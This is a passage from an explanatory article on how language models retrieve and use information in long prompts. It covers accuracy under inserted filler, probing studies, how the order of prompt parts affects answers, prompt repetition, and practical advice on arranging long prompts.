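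| Model | Task | 0 | 7,500 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adding variables | 97.0% | 62.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School maths | 86.1% | 82.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Exam questions | 62.8% | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Writing code | 57.3% | 35.3% | 7.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Adding variables | 66.0% | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Mistral-7B | School maths | 64.5% | 59.7% | 49.4% |
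| Mistral-7B | Exam questions | 53.8% | 46.3% | 42.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Writing code | 34.8% | 26.3% | 26.9% |

This is strong evidence that a full vector doesn't cause these failures, because the blocked tokens couldn't take up any room in it. Du and colleagues suspect the cause is a bias from training, because models may learn to handle some distances between tokens better than others. The effect varies between models. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and 1 point on exam questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school maths.

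The title's phrase "perfect retrieval" overstates the result, though. A model that can recite a passage on request may still fail to retrieve it when solving the problem. Reciting also spreads retrieval over many tokens, each with its own attention queries. The experiment shows that the facts were accessible, but not that they reached the last position when the model answered.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* gives more direct evidence that information can reach the last position and go unused. A probe could recover the correct value from the last layer's vector on trials where the model answered wrongly, though less often as distance grew. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's accuracy on these trials fell from 74 per cent with 256 tokens of filler to 39 per cent with 512, where the model got every trial wrong. With greater distance, therefore, less of the value seems to reach the last position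 in readable form, and the model seems to get worse at using what does arrive.

Whether models fail to find the evidence or fail to use it depends on the task. In a controlled test of Qwen2.5-14B, *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) classified 36 per cent of cases as failures to locate the evidence in the full text. On HotpotQA's multi-passage questions, the figure was at most 1.5 per cent for any model. In *MemTrace* (2026), a simple search program found the evidence for 279 of 300 hard questions about long-term memory, but 220 of those 279 remained unsolved.

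There is some evidence that other text can interfere with a vector's contents. In *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model a text containing one of four passwords and asked for the password. When they added irrelevant text, the password became harder to read from the middle layers with a probe. Distinguishing four passwords takes only 2 bits, so the interference, like over-squashing, must have weakened the signal without filling the vector.

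### Why the order of a prompt matters

Because no position can attend to later ones, a model encodes a document placed before the question without information about the question. It may do a lot of irrelevant processing and omit a comparison that the question requires. Answers might therefore be better when the question comes first.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, found the opposite for multiple-choice questions about short passages. They tested 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters on four datasets.

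| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| Passage, question, options, with attention from the options to the passage blocked | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| Question, options, passage, with the options' vectors taken from the first order | 60.5% |
| Question, options, passage, options again | 62.8% |

With the passage at the end, accuracy was almost the same as with no passage. The models could recite the options at least as well as in the other order, so losing track of the options does not explain this result. The gap between the two orders was 21 to 25 points for passages averaging 195 or 305 tokens, and 6 to 7 points for those averaging about 70.

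Ok and Lee attribute this to what the options' vectors can contain. If the passage comes first, each option can attend to it, so the model can check the option against the passage at the option's position. If the passage comes last, the options' vectors contain nothing from it, so the model has to do the whole comparison at the last position, in a single pass.

The interventions support this account but don't fully confirm it. Transplanting the options' vectors recovered only 6 of the 14.7 points. Blocking attention reduced accuracy to 42.5 per cent, well below the 54.5 per cent for the reversed order. The options can't attend to the passage in either case, so the block must also lower accuracy in some other way.

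*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) found a related pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images. When the question came after the image, blocking the last position's attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. When the question came first, the same block had no effect, but blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. In both orders, the last position relied on the part that came later, which had already attended to the earlier part.

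Writing the prompt twice is a simple way to let every part of it attend to every other part. The document in the second copy can attend to the question in the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* on seven commercial models available in early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they told to answer without reasoning. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never made them significantly worse. At the significance level they used, chance alone would produce three or four significant improvements and about as many significant declines.

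Repeating the prompt helped most on tasks where the question comes only at the end. Asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21 per cent of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97 per cent with two. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the final-position vector is full. Repeating the text doubles its length, adds no information and leaves the vector the same size, yet the answers improve. The second copy gives the model better-prepared keys and values to retrieve from.

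*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither improved nor harmed performance on three question-answering datasets. If the document comes first, the question's tokens can already attend to all of it, and repeating the question doesn't change the document's vectors.

### Arranging a long prompt

The most direct advice is to put the question and any answer options after the document. Ok and Lee's results support this for short passages and models of up to 9 billion parameters. Extending the advice to book-length documents and the newest models is a plausible inference, because the models that use causal attention face the same restriction. If the options have to come before the document, repeating them afterward helps.

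Repeating the whole prompt is worth trying when the prompt is short and the model answers without reasoning. Repetition did not make the answers longer, and it slowed only the two Claude models, and only on very long requests. If a document fills most of the context window, a second copy may not fit.

Important facts are best placed near the question, or at least not in the middle of the context. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, with 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 trials. The researchers knew in advance which value the question would ask for, but users often don't. Restating an instruction late in a conversation might similarly counteract a system prompt's fading influence, but this is again an inference.

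If the relevant passages aren't known in advance but are easy to find, the model can first copy them out and then answer from a new, short prompt containing only those passages and the question. Du and colleagues tested this on school maths problems with 26,250 tokens of inserted essays, and Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o was already better at such tasks and gained at most 4 points on RULER's questions about documents. The method can make answers worse if the model leaves out a necessary passage, because the second prompt won't contain it.

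Written reasoning has a similar benefit without a second prompt. Every reasoning token comes after the whole prompt and can attend to both the document and the question, so the model can retrieve new information at each step. In Ok and Lee's test, step-by-step reasoning roughly halved the gap between the two orders, from 14.7 to 7.5 points. It also made prompt repetition largely unnecessary in Leviathan and colleagues' tests, where repetition had 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties, perhaps because models often begin their reasoning by restating the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that switching off retrieval heads harmed Mistral-7B's step-by-step answers but hardly affected its immediate answers on the same tests. Reasoning should therefore help most when an answer combines several passages, provided the model can find them.

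Step-by-step reasoning helps less when the number of steps grows with the text. In Yen and colleagues' tests, raising the reasoning allowance from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes improved scores, but a further increase to 32,000 added little. Several open models did worse than the base versions they were trained from. For a long record of transactions or edits, having the model write a program to process it would probably work better than reasoning through every entry. The experiments did not test this, because Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code.
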